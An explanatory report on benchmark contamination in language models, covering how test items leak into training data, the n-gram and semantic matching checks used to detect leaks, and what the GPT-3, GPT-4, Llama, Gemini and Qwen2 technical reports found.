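# How frontier AI labs report and handle benchmark contamination

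## What is benchmark contamination, and how do labs check for it?

Benchmark contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test items, their answers or close variants of them in a model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, which researchers use to compare AI models. When companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta release a language model, they publish its scores on benchmarks made up of exam questions, mathematics problems or programming tasks. Readers take those scores as evidence of how well the model can answer similar questions that it wasn't trained on. That inference fails if the model was trained on the test questions.

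Contamination is hard to rule out because of how developers now build models. In older machine learning, whoever designed an evaluation generally specified both the training set and the test set, according to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Today, developers assemble their own training data, much of it from the web, and often keep it private, while other people write the benchmarks and often post them publicly.

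A leaked test item can raise a model's score without any gain in ability. A language model learns by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) in its training text from the tokens before it. If that text contains a question followed by its answer, the model is trained to produce that answer after that question. It can then repeat the answer in the test without doing the arithmetic or reasoning the item is meant to measure, but the memorized answer doesn't help with a similar question that has different numbers.

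Exposure to test items does not always help a model, though. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, ask whether an item that appears word for word once in 1.4 trillion tokens of training text gives a model any unfair advantage, which they treat as an empirical question. How many items leaked is a separate question from how much the leak raised the score, since a benchmark can have many leaked items and a score that hardly depends on them.

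### How test items get into the training data

In the simplest case, benchmark designers post their items on public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and the programs that collect web pages for training copy them. Other benchmarks consist partly of text that was already public. SQuAD, a reading test, consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, so a model trained on Wikipedia has seen the passages, though not necessarily the questions. Zhang and colleagues add that testing can itself cause contamination, because a researcher who evaluates a model on its developer's servers has to send it the items, and the developer may store them and train a later model on them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, lists two more sources: public datasets that happen to include a benchmark's test portion, and synthetic data (training text that a model wrote) built from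 benchmark problems.

Some benchmark designers mark their files with a canary string, a unique marker that developers can search for to exclude the files from training data. If a finished model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on the files. The method works only if designers include the string and developers filter for it. Even then, a search misses copies of test items that circulate without the string, as well as the benchmark's source text, which never had it. A search can also flag web pages that mention the string but contain no test items.

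Leaks can also happen at different stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a large, general collection of text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller set of worked examples, typically requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a reward strengthens whatever led to success. A check may cover only some of these stages. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on two Nvidia models, describes a check of the data used after pre-training, which removed 14,793 fine-tuning samples and 5,878 reinforcement-learning samples. *K2-Horizon* describes a scan of all the training data, which found the highest rate of matches, 0.026% of documents, in fine-tuning data for reasoning. A lab that searches only its pre-training text could therefore miss the worst contamination.

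### Removing leaks and measuring their effect

Developers can check for contamination before training by searching the training data for documents that match test items and removing them, which is called decontamination. They can also check after training, when they try to measure whether the remaining matches inflated the model's score.

Developers often report decontamination figures as a share of the training data. These figures are easy to misread, because a small share of that data can match a much larger share of the benchmark questions. The samples that the Nemotron team removed made up about 0.09% of the data it searched, but they matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the total, across 22 of the 30 benchmarks checked.

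To estimate how much contamination raised a model's score, the developer first computes each item's overlap, the share of its text that also occurs in the training data. Overlap is a sign of contamination, not proof of it. The developer flags items above some threshold, and the rest form the clean subset. The estimated performance gain is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean subset.

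Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the check flags 400. The model answers 80% of all items correctly but only 74% of the 600 clean ones, so the estimated performance gain is 6 percentage points. It got 800 items right overall and 444 of the clean ones, so it got 356 of the 400 flagged items right. That is 89%, 15 points above its score on the clean items. The gain equals the flagged share multiplied by this gap, here 0.4 × 15 = 6 points. If the gap were the same but only 20 items were flagged, the gain would be 0.3 points, too little to matter for most comparisons between models.

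The estimated gain could also be due to chance. To account for this, Singh and colleagues divide the gain by a standard error, σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of item scores on the full benchmark and N is the number of clean items. In the example, σ is 0.4 and the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the 6-point gain is nearly four times the standard error. If the clean subset had only 60 items, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the same gain could easily be due to chance.

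Even a solid gain does not prove memorisation, since the flagged items may be easier. The estimate can also be too low, because any leaked item the check misses stays in the clean subset and raises its score.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training models to reason in a language with little available text, reports a case similar to the invented one. Its logic test and part of its training data came from the same pool of puzzles. The script that assembled the data checked the other sources but not this one, because the researchers assumed that the pool was used only for evaluation. A later check flagged 175 of 450 items (38.9%). Removing those items changed one model's score by only 0.7 points and another's by 22.2.

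A more direct test is to remove the matching text and train the model again. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* with a small model of 1.34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They were testing a way of selecting training documents whose vocabulary resembles a benchmark's, so leaked test items could have explained their gains. They deleted the 0.13% of documents that matched a test item, repeated the selection and retrained from scratch. Accuracy went from 62.39% to 62.17%, a change within ordinary variation between runs. Rescoring without the flagged items had also suggested that leakage didn't explain the gains. Retraining a large model costs so much that developers usually have to rely on scores from the clean subset.

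### How n-gram matching works

Most checks look for shared runs of text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens or words, so a 13-gram is a run of 13. The program usually begins by normalising the text by putting it in lower case, stripping the punctuation and splitting it into words or tokens. It then slides a window of width n along each test item, one step at a time, so an item of k tokens yields k − n + 1 n-grams.

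The program stores all the test n-grams in a hash table, which allows very fast look-ups. Test sets are small and training sets often run to several terabytes, so the program holds the test n-grams in memory and reads through the training data once. It splits each training document into n-grams, looks up each one and marks those that match. The last step is to turn the marks into a score for each test item.

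Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing so. G(x) is the set of n-grams in a test item x, and G(D) is the set of n-grams in the training data D. Vertical bars denote the number of n-grams in a set, and ∩ denotes the n-grams that two sets share.

- Binary overlap = min(|G(x) ∩ G(D)|, 1). The item scores 1 if at least one n-gram matches and 0 if none does.
- Jaccard overlap = |G(x) ∩ G(D)| / |G(x)|. This is the fraction of the item's n-grams that match.
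- Token overlap = (tokens of x that lie in at least one matching n-gram) / (all tokens of x). Each token counts once, even where matching n-grams share it.

Their example is the 12-word sentence "this is a fake example sentence for showing how we compute metrics", which contains ten 3-grams. If three of these, "this is a", "is a fake" and "for showing how", occur in the training data, binary overlap is 1 and Jaccard overlap is 3/10. Token overlap is 7/12, because the first two matches share two words and together cover four, and the third covers three more.

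Whether this sentence counts as contaminated depends on the rule. A rule that flags any match would flag it. A rule that requires 70% of the n-grams to match, as Google used with 8-grams for PaLM, would not flag it, because only 30% match. Neither would the threshold of 80% of tokens that Zhang and colleagues use to identify a likely leak. With n = 5, no run of matching words is long enough, so all three metrics give zero.

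Short n-grams produce coincidental matches, and long ones miss lightly edited items. Even 13 words can be a stock phrase. One question stem from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, is 14 words long, so any two questions that use it share a 13-gram. *CIDR* (2026), which describes a collection of industrial source code, reports the same problem in programs. Its 13-gram filter removed 907 files, 380 of which matched a single test task because they shared a generic way of splitting a list. Such false matches do little harm in decontamination, where they removed a few hundred files out of 404,720. They do more harm in a clean-subset comparison, because they put uncontaminated items in the flagged group and make the difference between the groups harder to detect.

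No single threshold suits every benchmark. Singh and colleagues looked for the threshold at which the estimated gain stood out most clearly from noise, and found values from 0.04 for one benchmark to 0.40 for another. On three mathematics and programming benchmarks, their most lenient settings could flag up to about 90% of the items without any significant gain for one family of models. Developers also use different values of n. In 2026 the *K2-Horizon* team matched 8-grams, while *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used 10-grams. OpenAI's GPT-4 report compared strings of characters instead. Two labs can therefore count correctly and still publish different contamination rates for the same benchmark and training data.

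### The pattern that GPT-3 set

Much of this practice goes back to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which said that developers commonly trained large models without investigating contamination. OpenAI had analysed overlap for GPT-2, but only after training. For GPT-3, the team tried to remove the overlap before training.

Its filter searched the training data for any 13-gram that occurred in a benchmark. At each match it cut out the 13-gram and a window of 200 characters around it, which split the document into pieces. It discarded pieces shorter than 200 characters, and dropped the whole document if the cuts left more than ten pieces. An earlier version had deleted a document after a single match, so it could remove a whole book because a Wikipedia article in a test set quoted one line from it. The team also ignored 13-grams that occurred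 in more than ten training documents, since most of these were legal boilerplate or common cultural phrases.

A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and the team noticed only after GPT-3 had been trained on the text. Retraining would have cost too much, so the team measured the contamination instead. It flagged every test item that shared an n-gram with the training data, with n between 8 and 13 for most benchmarks, and scored GPT-3 again on the remaining items.

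The flagged shares were often high, above 50% for a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores barely moved. A few cases show how much judgement the numbers still needed:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Items flagged | Full score | Clean-subset score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | physical common sense | 526 of 1,838 | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| DROP | reading comprehension | 8,898 of 9,536 | 36.5 | 29.5 |
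| LAMBADA | predicting a passage's last word | 2,209 of 5,153 | 86.4 | 86.0 |

DROP has the largest gap, which Brown and colleagues thought was more likely due to the few remaining clean items differing in kind from the rest than to contamination. Every matching document contained the source passage, which the test supplies anyway, but not the questions or answers. LAMBADA had substantial real leakage, but it had almost no effect on the results. On PIQA, a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. This suggested that the flagged items were just easier, but they could not prove it and marked the result with an asterisk. They withheld the results for five language-modelling benchmarks because these were almost entirely present in the training data, which left no usable clean subset.

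They also acknowledged a weakness that applies to every later clean-subset comparison. Memorisation might inflate the full score while the clean subset happens to be easier, so the two effects cancel out and the scores look the same. They considered this unlikely because so many benchmarks showed shifts near zero, and because small models showed similar shifts. This argument is reasonable for the benchmarks as a group, but it doesn't rule out an inflated score on any single one.

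Other developers soon copied the method and its caveats. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) repeated the analysis and marked two of its results with asterisks. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a model with more than 1.6 trillion tokens of training data, also flagged a benchmark item for any match with that data. This rule left only 38 of one benchmark's 1,000 items clean, too few for a useful comparison.

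GPT-3's 13-gram check is still in use. *CIDR* calls 13-gram matching the standard procedure for models that write code. In July 2026 Tao, Peng and colleagues, in *Beyond Rephrasing*, described how a group including Tencent researchers filtered 686,000 machine-written textbooks before training on them. The group adapted the rule to mixed Chinese and English text by counting each Chinese character as half a word, and removed the 579 books that had even one shared 13-gram. As Tao and colleagues point out, the filter finds only verbatim overlap, so a paraphrased test item would have passed.

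## What did the GPT-4, Llama and Gemini reports do, and what did they find?

### GPT-4 (March 2023)

For GPT-4, OpenAI replaced its 13-gram check with a simpler one, described in an appendix to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI kept only the letters and digits in the test items and the pre-training data. It then drew three random 50-character strings, roughly ten English words each, from each test item, or used the whole item if it was shorter than that. It flagged an item if any of these strings appeared in a training document, then recomputed the score without the flagged items.

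Three draws are enough to catch an item that the training data contains word for word, because every possible string matches. They are less reliable for partial copies. If a share p of an item's possible strings occurs in the training data, the chance that at least one of three independent draws matches is 1 − (1 − p)³. The check therefore catches about 14% of items when p = 5%, about 49% when p = 20%, and 87.5% when p = 50%.

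Sampling is least reliable for long questions. The Kaitchup newsletter's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* gives the example of a bar exam question with about 1,500 possible strings, of which OpenAI checked three. OpenAI flagged none of the 400 bar exam questions, but this method can't rule out that parts of some of them had leaked. Later tools avoid sampling. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), for instance, checks a 50-character string starting at every word of a benchmark item and computes the share that match.

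OpenAI acknowledged other limits. The check could miss a test item if the copy in the training data differed slightly. It also used only the question or its context, not the answer, so it could flag an item even if the model had never seen the solution.

GPT-4's best-known results came from exams written for people. OpenAI took the most recent official past papers it could find, or bought practice material from 2022 and 2023. Most of GPT-4's pre-training data ended in September 2021, but the check still flagged a large share of some exams. These are some of the results, with scores as percentages of the maximum:

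| Exam or part of an exam | Questions | Flagged | Full score | Clean-subset score | Score on flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 400 | 0% | 74.5 | 74.5 | none |
| MKSAP (medical knowledge) | 1,080 | 18.5% | 74.7 | 75.1 | 73.0 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 100 | 39.0% | 76.0 | 83.6 | 64.1 |
| AP US History, multiple choice | 55 | 63.6% | 96.4 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| AP English Literature, multiple choice | 55 | 81.8% | 72.7 | 60.0 | 75.6 |
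| GRE Writing | 2 | 100% | 66.7 | none | 66.7 |

OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on the overall results. Its main argument was that removing the flagged questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them. Its table lists the change for 33 exam parts with at least one flagged question. The score fell in 17, rose in 15 and stayed the same in one. As a precaution, OpenAI published the lower of each exam's scores with and without the flagged questions. For the LSAT, it published the full-test score of 163 rather than the 169 without flagged questions.

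The column that gives these changes is easy to misread. Its figures are the change from the full score to the clean score, as a percentage of the full score, but its caption describes a difference between scores on clean and contaminated questions. For the LSAT, the column shows 10.01%, but the estimated performance gain is −7.6 percentage points.

Many of the exams are too small to show whether contamination raised scores. AP English Literature has an estimated gain of 12.7 points, but only ten clean questions remained and the standard error is about 14 points. The medical exam is better evidence for OpenAI. It has 880 clean questions, and its score changed by only 0.4 points, well within the standard error of about 1.5.

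The LSAT result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 did much worse on the flagged questions than on the others, so the flagged questions were probably harder. OpenAI put GPT-4's score on the unflagged questions at the 97th percentile. The Kaitchup objects that nobody has taken an LSAT with 39% of its questions removed, so there are no human results to compare with that score.

OpenAI ran a similar check on academic benchmarks, usually on a random sample of 1,000 items. The check flagged about 0.6% of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and about 21% of DROP. Removing the flagged DROP items raised the score on the sample from 82.5 to 82.8. The check flagged the highest share, 25%, on HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions from descriptions. Removing those problems lowered the score from 67.0% to 65.6%.

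During the contamination check, OpenAI found that it had accidentally included portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, in GPT-4's training data, so it left that benchmark out of its results. It had deliberately included part of the training portion of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to improve GPT-4's mathematical reasoning. Although the check flagged only about 1% of the GSM8K test problems, GPT-4 had trained on problems of the same kind, so OpenAI advised readers to treat its 92.0% as between the score of a model new to the benchmark and that of a model tuned for it.

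OpenAI did not check for test questions in the data it used after pre-training, when it trained GPT-4 on people's judgements of its responses. It argued that this dataset was far smaller than the pre-training data and unlikely to contain any particular question. GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams was 73.7% before this stage and 74.0% after it, so leaked questions in this data can't have raised the average much. The same reasoning doesn't apply to TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, because GPT-4's score on it improved greatly during this stage.

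### The Codeforces finding

Outside researchers soon found signs that GPT-4 had memorised programming problems. Horace He tested it on easy problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming competitions, and it solved 10 out of 10 from before 2021 but 0 out of 10 recent ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described his test in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*.

GPT-4 solved all ten of the older problems and none of the ten recent ones, and 20 problems are enough to rule out luck as the explanation. If a problem's date made no difference, the chance that the ten solved problems would be exactly the ten older ones is 1 in 184,756. But the sample is too small to measure the success rates precisely. A model that could solve a quarter of recent easy problems would still fail all ten about 6% of the time.

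The split also doesn't show the cause, because newer "easy" problems might be harder. Narayanan and Kapoor's own test makes that less likely. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from 2021 dated before 5 September but none dated after 12 September. Most of GPT-4's training data ended that same week, so a sudden jump in difficulty then would be a strange coincidence. They did not say how many problems they tried. When they prompted GPT-4 with just the title of a problem, it produced a link to the contest the problem came from, which it could only have memorised.

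This evidence undermines any general assumption that exposure to test items hardly helps GPT-4. It is consistent with the Codeforces rating that OpenAI published, which was based on recent contests and placed GPT-4 below the 5th percentile. It doesn't show that the exam scores were inflated, since exam questions may be less widely copied online than solutions to popular programming problems.

AI Snake Oil called OpenAI's detection method "superficial and sloppy" because it would miss a leaked question if the names and numbers were changed. The article recommends comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, because a reworded question's embedding would still be close to the original's. It acknowledges that there is no objective answer to how similar is too similar.

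### Llama 2 (July 2023)

*Llama 2* (2023) criticized the 13-gram rule for treating an item with one matching phrase the same as one copied in full. Meta wanted to know how much of each item had leaked.

They first converted each item into tokens in the exact form in which the model would receive it during the test. They counted a token as contaminated if it lay in a run of more than 10 tokens that also occurred in the training data. To allow for differences in formatting, a run could differ from the training text in up to four positions, but not in its first ten tokens or at its end. The share of contaminated tokens then put each item into two of four overlapping groups:

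- "clean": under 20%
- "not clean": 20% or more
- "not dirty": under 80%
- "dirty": 80% or more

An item can reach a high percentage because many short runs match different documents, even if no single document contains the question. The team therefore repeated the analysis with minimum run lengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens. For each affected benchmark, they reported the longest minimum length at which it still seemed to benefit from contamination.

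To decide whether a benchmark had benefited, they computed Z = (X̄ − μ)/σ for each group, where X̄ is the model's average score on the group, μ is the average expected for a random sample of the same size, and σ is the standard deviation of that average. They considered a benchmark affected only if Z was above 2 or below −2 for all four groups. If contamination helped, the model should score below its average on the clean items and above it on the dirty ones. The four conditions amount to little more than two, because "not clean" is everything outside "clean" and "not dirty" is everything outside "dirty". If the model scores below average on one group in a pair, it has to score above average on the other.

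Only HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events, and the humanities part of MMLU met the conditions for both model sizes shown (7 billion and 70 billion parameters). For the larger model, the humanities questions also slightly affected the overall MMLU score.

| Benchmark | Model size | Share of items "dirty" | Average score | "Clean" items | "Dirty" items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
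| HellaSwag | 7B | 8.4% | 73.3 | 70.5 | 83.7 |
| HellaSwag | 70B | 8.4% | 82.5 | 80.0 | 92.2 |
| MMLU humanities | 7B | 11.1% | 42.9 | 40.8 | 56.9 |
| MMLU humanities | 70B | 11.1% | 65.3 | 62.2 | 85.8 |
| MMLU overall | 70B | 10.9% | 68.9 | 68.0 | 78.2 |

The estimated performance gains for the 70B model are therefore 2.5 points on HellaSwag, 3.1 on the humanities questions and 0.9 on MMLU overall. Meta's researchers wrote that the larger model seemed to have benefited more, as one might expect. The humanities results support this, since the gap between dirty and clean items is 23.6 points for the larger model and 16.1 for the smaller. On HellaSwag, the larger model has more extreme Z values but a slightly smaller gap, 12.2 points against 13.2.

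The team left out the results for every benchmark that failed the test. Readers can't tell whether those benchmarks had little contamination, a lot of contamination that didn't help, or too few dirty items to show an effect.

The percentage of matching tokens is also a poor guide to whether the answer leaked. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) separates items whose question alone appeared online from those that appeared with their answers. Llama models generally did worse on the question-only items than on those with answers, and sometimes worse than on clean items.

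### Gemini 1.0 (December 2023)

Google disclosed less about its method. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the company removed evaluation data from the training data before training and carried out an "extensive leaked data analysis" afterwards, but that description gives no matching rule, threshold or flagged share. The analysis found what Google called minor issues, and the company decided not to report results on some benchmarks, such as LAMBADA.

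Google trained its finished models for another hundred steps on website extracts that corresponded to the training portion of the HellaSwag benchmark. The pre-training data had not included these extracts. Google then tested the models on the validation portion, a separate set of questions. With one worked example in the prompt, Gemini Pro scored 89.6% and the larger Gemini Ultra scored 96.0%. GPT-4, also with one example, scored 92.3%.

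In Google's published comparison, which left out this extra training and used ten worked examples, Pro scored 84.7% and Ultra 87.8%, against 95.3% for GPT-4. Brief training on related web pages was thus enough to move Ultra from well behind GPT-4 to ahead of it.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because Google did not report one-example scores from before the extra training. The differences of 4.9 points for Pro and 8.2 for Ultra reflect both the training and the change from ten examples in the prompt to one. GPT-4 scored lower with one example than with ten, so if the same was true of Gemini, the training raised its scores by more than these differences.

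Google concluded that the benchmark is sensitive to what the pre-training data contains. The usual checks can miss this effect. If the extracts contained none of the validation questions, a search for those questions would have found nothing, even though the score rose.

Google's comparison table used Meta's clean scores for Llama 2, 80.0 on HellaSwag and 68.0 on MMLU, because Google had decontaminated its own models' data. For GPT-4, it used the HellaSwag score that OpenAI had reported. This score came from a secret set of questions that OpenAI could not check against its training data, but GPT-4 scored almost the same on the validation questions, which OpenAI had kept out of training.

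Google also used tests that the models were less likely to have seen. Some were recent, such as a 2023 translation test and problems from the 2022 and 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. Google wrote others itself without using web sources, such as the Python tasks in Natural2Code. Ultra led GPT-4 by 74.4% to 67.0% on HumanEval, but only by 74.9% to 73.9% on Natural2Code.

Leaked HumanEval problems could explain the smaller lead, but so could Google's method of comparison. Google took GPT-4's HumanEval score from OpenAI's March 2023 report but ran GPT-4 on Natural2Code itself in November, by which time the available model may have changed. Keeping a test unpublished prevents leaks from the web, but it also means outsiders can't inspect the questions or repeat the result.

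### Llama 3 and Qwen2 (July 2024)

A year after Llama 2, Meta changed its method again. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) largely followed the approach of Singh and colleagues. Meta's researchers used 8-grams to compute each item's token overlap with the pre-training data, and counted an item as contaminated if its overlap reached a threshold. For each benchmark, they chose the threshold that showed the largest statistically significant performance gain across three models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

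The method gave estimates for 15 of 21 benchmarks. Ten of them show the range:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Flagged | Gain, 8B | Gain, 70B | Gain, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | difficult reasoning tasks | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| AGIEval | exams written for people | 98% | 8.5 | 19.9 | 16.3 |
| HellaSwag | everyday common sense | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
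| QuAC | questions in a dialogue about a text | 99% | 2.4 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no reading questions | 96% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| WorldSense | reasoning about simple situations | 73% | −3.1 | −0.4 | 3.9 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Natural Questions | factual questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 1% | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The estimates for the other five are between −0.2 and 3.3 points. The check flagged about half the items in each of Natural Questions and PIQA, but the estimated gain was around 1 point on Natural Questions and around 8 on PIQA.

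Each flagged share depends on the threshold that produced the largest gain, so it is not an ordinary contamination rate. MATH is listed at 1% and SQuAD at 0%, but the researchers wrote that low thresholds flagged a lot of both, with no gain in performance. They suggested that contamination might not help on these benchmarks, or that longer n-grams might be needed to measure it.

Choosing the threshold with the largest gain also pushes the estimates upwards. The 41-point figure for BIG-Bench Hard needs particular caution because it compares the full score with the score on only 5% of the items. If those items came mostly from a few hard tasks, the gap would be large even without memorisation. However, Singh and colleagues had also found a large gain on this benchmark, 25%, for the largest original Llama model.

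Published contamination rates can change a lot from one report to the next, as they did for HellaSwag. In 2023, Meta's analysis classed 8.4% of the benchmark's items as dirty and estimated that contamination raised the 70B model's score by 2.5 points. In 2024, Meta flagged 85% of the items and estimated a gain of 14.8 points for a model of the same size. The training data, the matching rule and the threshold had all changed, so the two reports can't show whether contamination itself had become worse.

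The six benchmarks without an estimate, some of them among the most widely cited, were MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the Python problem sets HumanEval and MBPP, DROP, and the reading test RACE. For the first four, 8-gram overlap was so high even at strict thresholds that too little of each benchmark remained for a good comparison. A dash in Meta's table therefore means that the method failed and is not evidence that the benchmark is clean.

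Meta's researchers removed exact matches with the benchmarks' prompts from the data used after pre-training. They also tested the models on harder variants of some benchmarks, partly because a drop in score can point to overfitting, which means that a model has learned a particular test too closely. The models did substantially worse on the mathematics and question-answering variants. These variants were designed to be difficult, so the drop isn't good evidence of contamination by itself.

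Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), from the same month, adds a condition to n-gram matching based on the longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of tokens that two texts share in the same order, even with other tokens in between. The Qwen team removed a training text if the series it shared with a test text was at least 13 tokens long and made up at least 60% of the shorter text.

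To measure the remaining contamination, the team went back to flagging any test item that shared a 13-gram with the training data. This flagged 75% of HumanEval and 31.7% of MATH, but the team judged most flagged items to be false positives caused by common code snippets and standard equations. Without the flagged items, the 72-billion-parameter model's score rose from 86.0 to 87.0 on HumanEval and from 69.0 to 74.6 on MATH. The team took such results as a sign that contamination had not significantly affected performance. But the 5.6-point rise on MATH also suggests that the flagged problems were harder than the rest, which could hide any benefit from leaked problems.

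## How much do text-matching checks miss, and does it matter?

An n-gram check can only find text copied word for word. If someone replaces every eighth word of a test question, the longest unchanged run is seven words, so the new version shares no 8-gram with the original. For a 40-word question, five replacements are enough to avoid an 8-gram match, and three are enough to avoid a 13-gram match. The answer stays the same, so a model trained on the edited question can still learn it. N-gram checks also miss translations, summaries and many reformatted copies for the same reason.

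### Training on rephrased test items

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, measured how much a model can gain from such text. They had a language model reword each test item, and made it try again if a detector still recognised the result. In one GSM8K problem, "She eats three for breakfast every morning" became "She consumes three of them for her morning meal", with all the numbers unchanged. They then trained small Llama models on the reworded items and tested them on the originals. These are the results for the versions with 13 billion parameters:

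| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after training on rephrased items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | Code Llama | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4, a much stronger model, had scored 92.0 on GSM8K and 67.0 on HumanEval. Yang and colleagues describe the MMLU result as on par with GPT-4's too. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions also worked, raising Llama 2's score to 80.9.

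This was deliberate cheating with the whole test set, and for MMLU the models trained on it 16 times. The experiment therefore shows how far a score can rise while the training data still passes an n-gram check, but not how much an accidental leak usually adds.

Yang and colleagues proposed a two-step detector for rephrased test items. For each test item, a program compares embeddings to find the few most similar training examples. A strong language model such as GPT-4 then judges whether each one is the same question. The language model reads only a few examples per test item, however large the training set is.

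They tested the detector on three MMLU subjects, using 100 rephrased pairs and 100 random pairs. They scored it by F1, which is 1 if a detector flags every true match and nothing else. On rephrased and translated items, the new detector scored at least 0.94 and a 10-gram check scored 0. The zero was expected, because they had picked rewordings that evade detection. Embeddings alone were unreliable because no single threshold worked for every subject. A threshold of 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions, while 0.8 would miss rephrased sociology questions.

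Their detector also found rephrased versions of 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems (18.9%) in a 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack, a large public training set of source code. It found 21 (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a public set of programming examples generated by an OpenAI model, so synthetic data can include test items that nobody meant to copy. Anthropic later found rephrased questions from the AIME, a mathematics competition, in its training data.

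These counts depend on which questions are treated as the same. One of the CodeAlpaca matches asks for a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, which a beginner's course might easily include. Another match pairs an MMLU question about the meat in a Reuben sandwich with a training example that describes the sandwich and asks the same thing. Singh and colleagues argue that a verbatim copy of a factual question is contamination, but other text with the same meaning often isn't, because a model has to learn facts from somewhere.

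### Semantic duplicates in an open training set

The largest search for such near-copies is by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that are worded differently from a test item but would teach a model to solve it. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish, covering all the data used after pre-training and a random 1% of the pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total.

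They compared embeddings to find the closest training examples for each test item, and then had a language model judge up to 100 candidates from each of five datasets. At least one semantic duplicate turned up for every problem in MBPP and for 75.9% of the Codeforces problems. They then applied several developers' published filters to the duplicates they had found:

| Filter | Codeforces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
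|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13-grams) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4 (50-character strings) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison somewhat understates how well the filters work. The Olmo team had already decontaminated the data, which had probably removed some of the easy matches. The definition of a duplicate is also broad, since it includes training problems that are more general than the test item. The rate also depends on how many potential matches are checked for each problem. The single closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of Codeforces problems.

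Approximate text matching can catch some of the contamination that exact matching misses. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that runs such searches on very large text collections. The paper lists 36 benchmark items that only the approximate search flagged, and manual checks confirmed contamination in some of them.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether semantic duplicates raise scores by rewriting half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. They then trained Olmo 3 on the rewritten items with worked solutions. Its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 85.8% on the half they had rewritten, and to 86.2% on the other half.

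This is a serious problem for clean-subset comparisons. Even a perfect detector would put the untouched half of the test in the clean subset, where the model scored 86.2%. It scored 86.0% on the whole test, so the estimated performance gain would be −0.2 points, although the training had raised the score by 20 points.

The effect varied a lot between benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rewritten items barely helped, and one way of rewriting them lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. On MBPP, rewritten items raised accuracy on the untouched half from 46.4% to 53.6%, but also on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%. The gain on both looks more like a real improvement at short Python problems than memorisation.

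Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a contamination rate they considered realistic, with four duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on held-out MuSR items than the same models trained on clean data. But they based this rate on MBPP, whose short exercises are common online. Their search of the Olmo data had found no duplicates of MuSR items.

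### How the matching rule changes the estimate

Text matching can also miss verbatim leaks if the rule is too strict. Singh and colleagues compared four ways of scoring overlap on 13 benchmarks, using seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. Three were rules labs had already used: the share of n-grams that match, the share of tokens that match, and Llama 2's version, which tolerates a few mismatches. They added a fourth, called longest match, which counts only the tokens in the longest matching run, so an item can't get a high score from many short phrases in unrelated documents.

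Longest match did best overall. It detected a statistically significant performance gain in 54 of the 91 model-benchmark combinations, against 33 to 37 for the other rules. It was also the only rule to detect a gain on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP. On HellaSwag, however, the other three rules gave a clearer signal.

Checks using shorter n-grams worked better than those using longer ones. On PIQA, 67.9% of items shared an 8-gram with Llama's training data but only 33.8% shared a 10-gram, and the extra items seemed to have helped the largest model. Checks that ignored text occurring only once in the training data also missed items that mattered. Tolerating mismatches made almost no difference, perhaps because the rule allowed replaced words but not added or missing ones.

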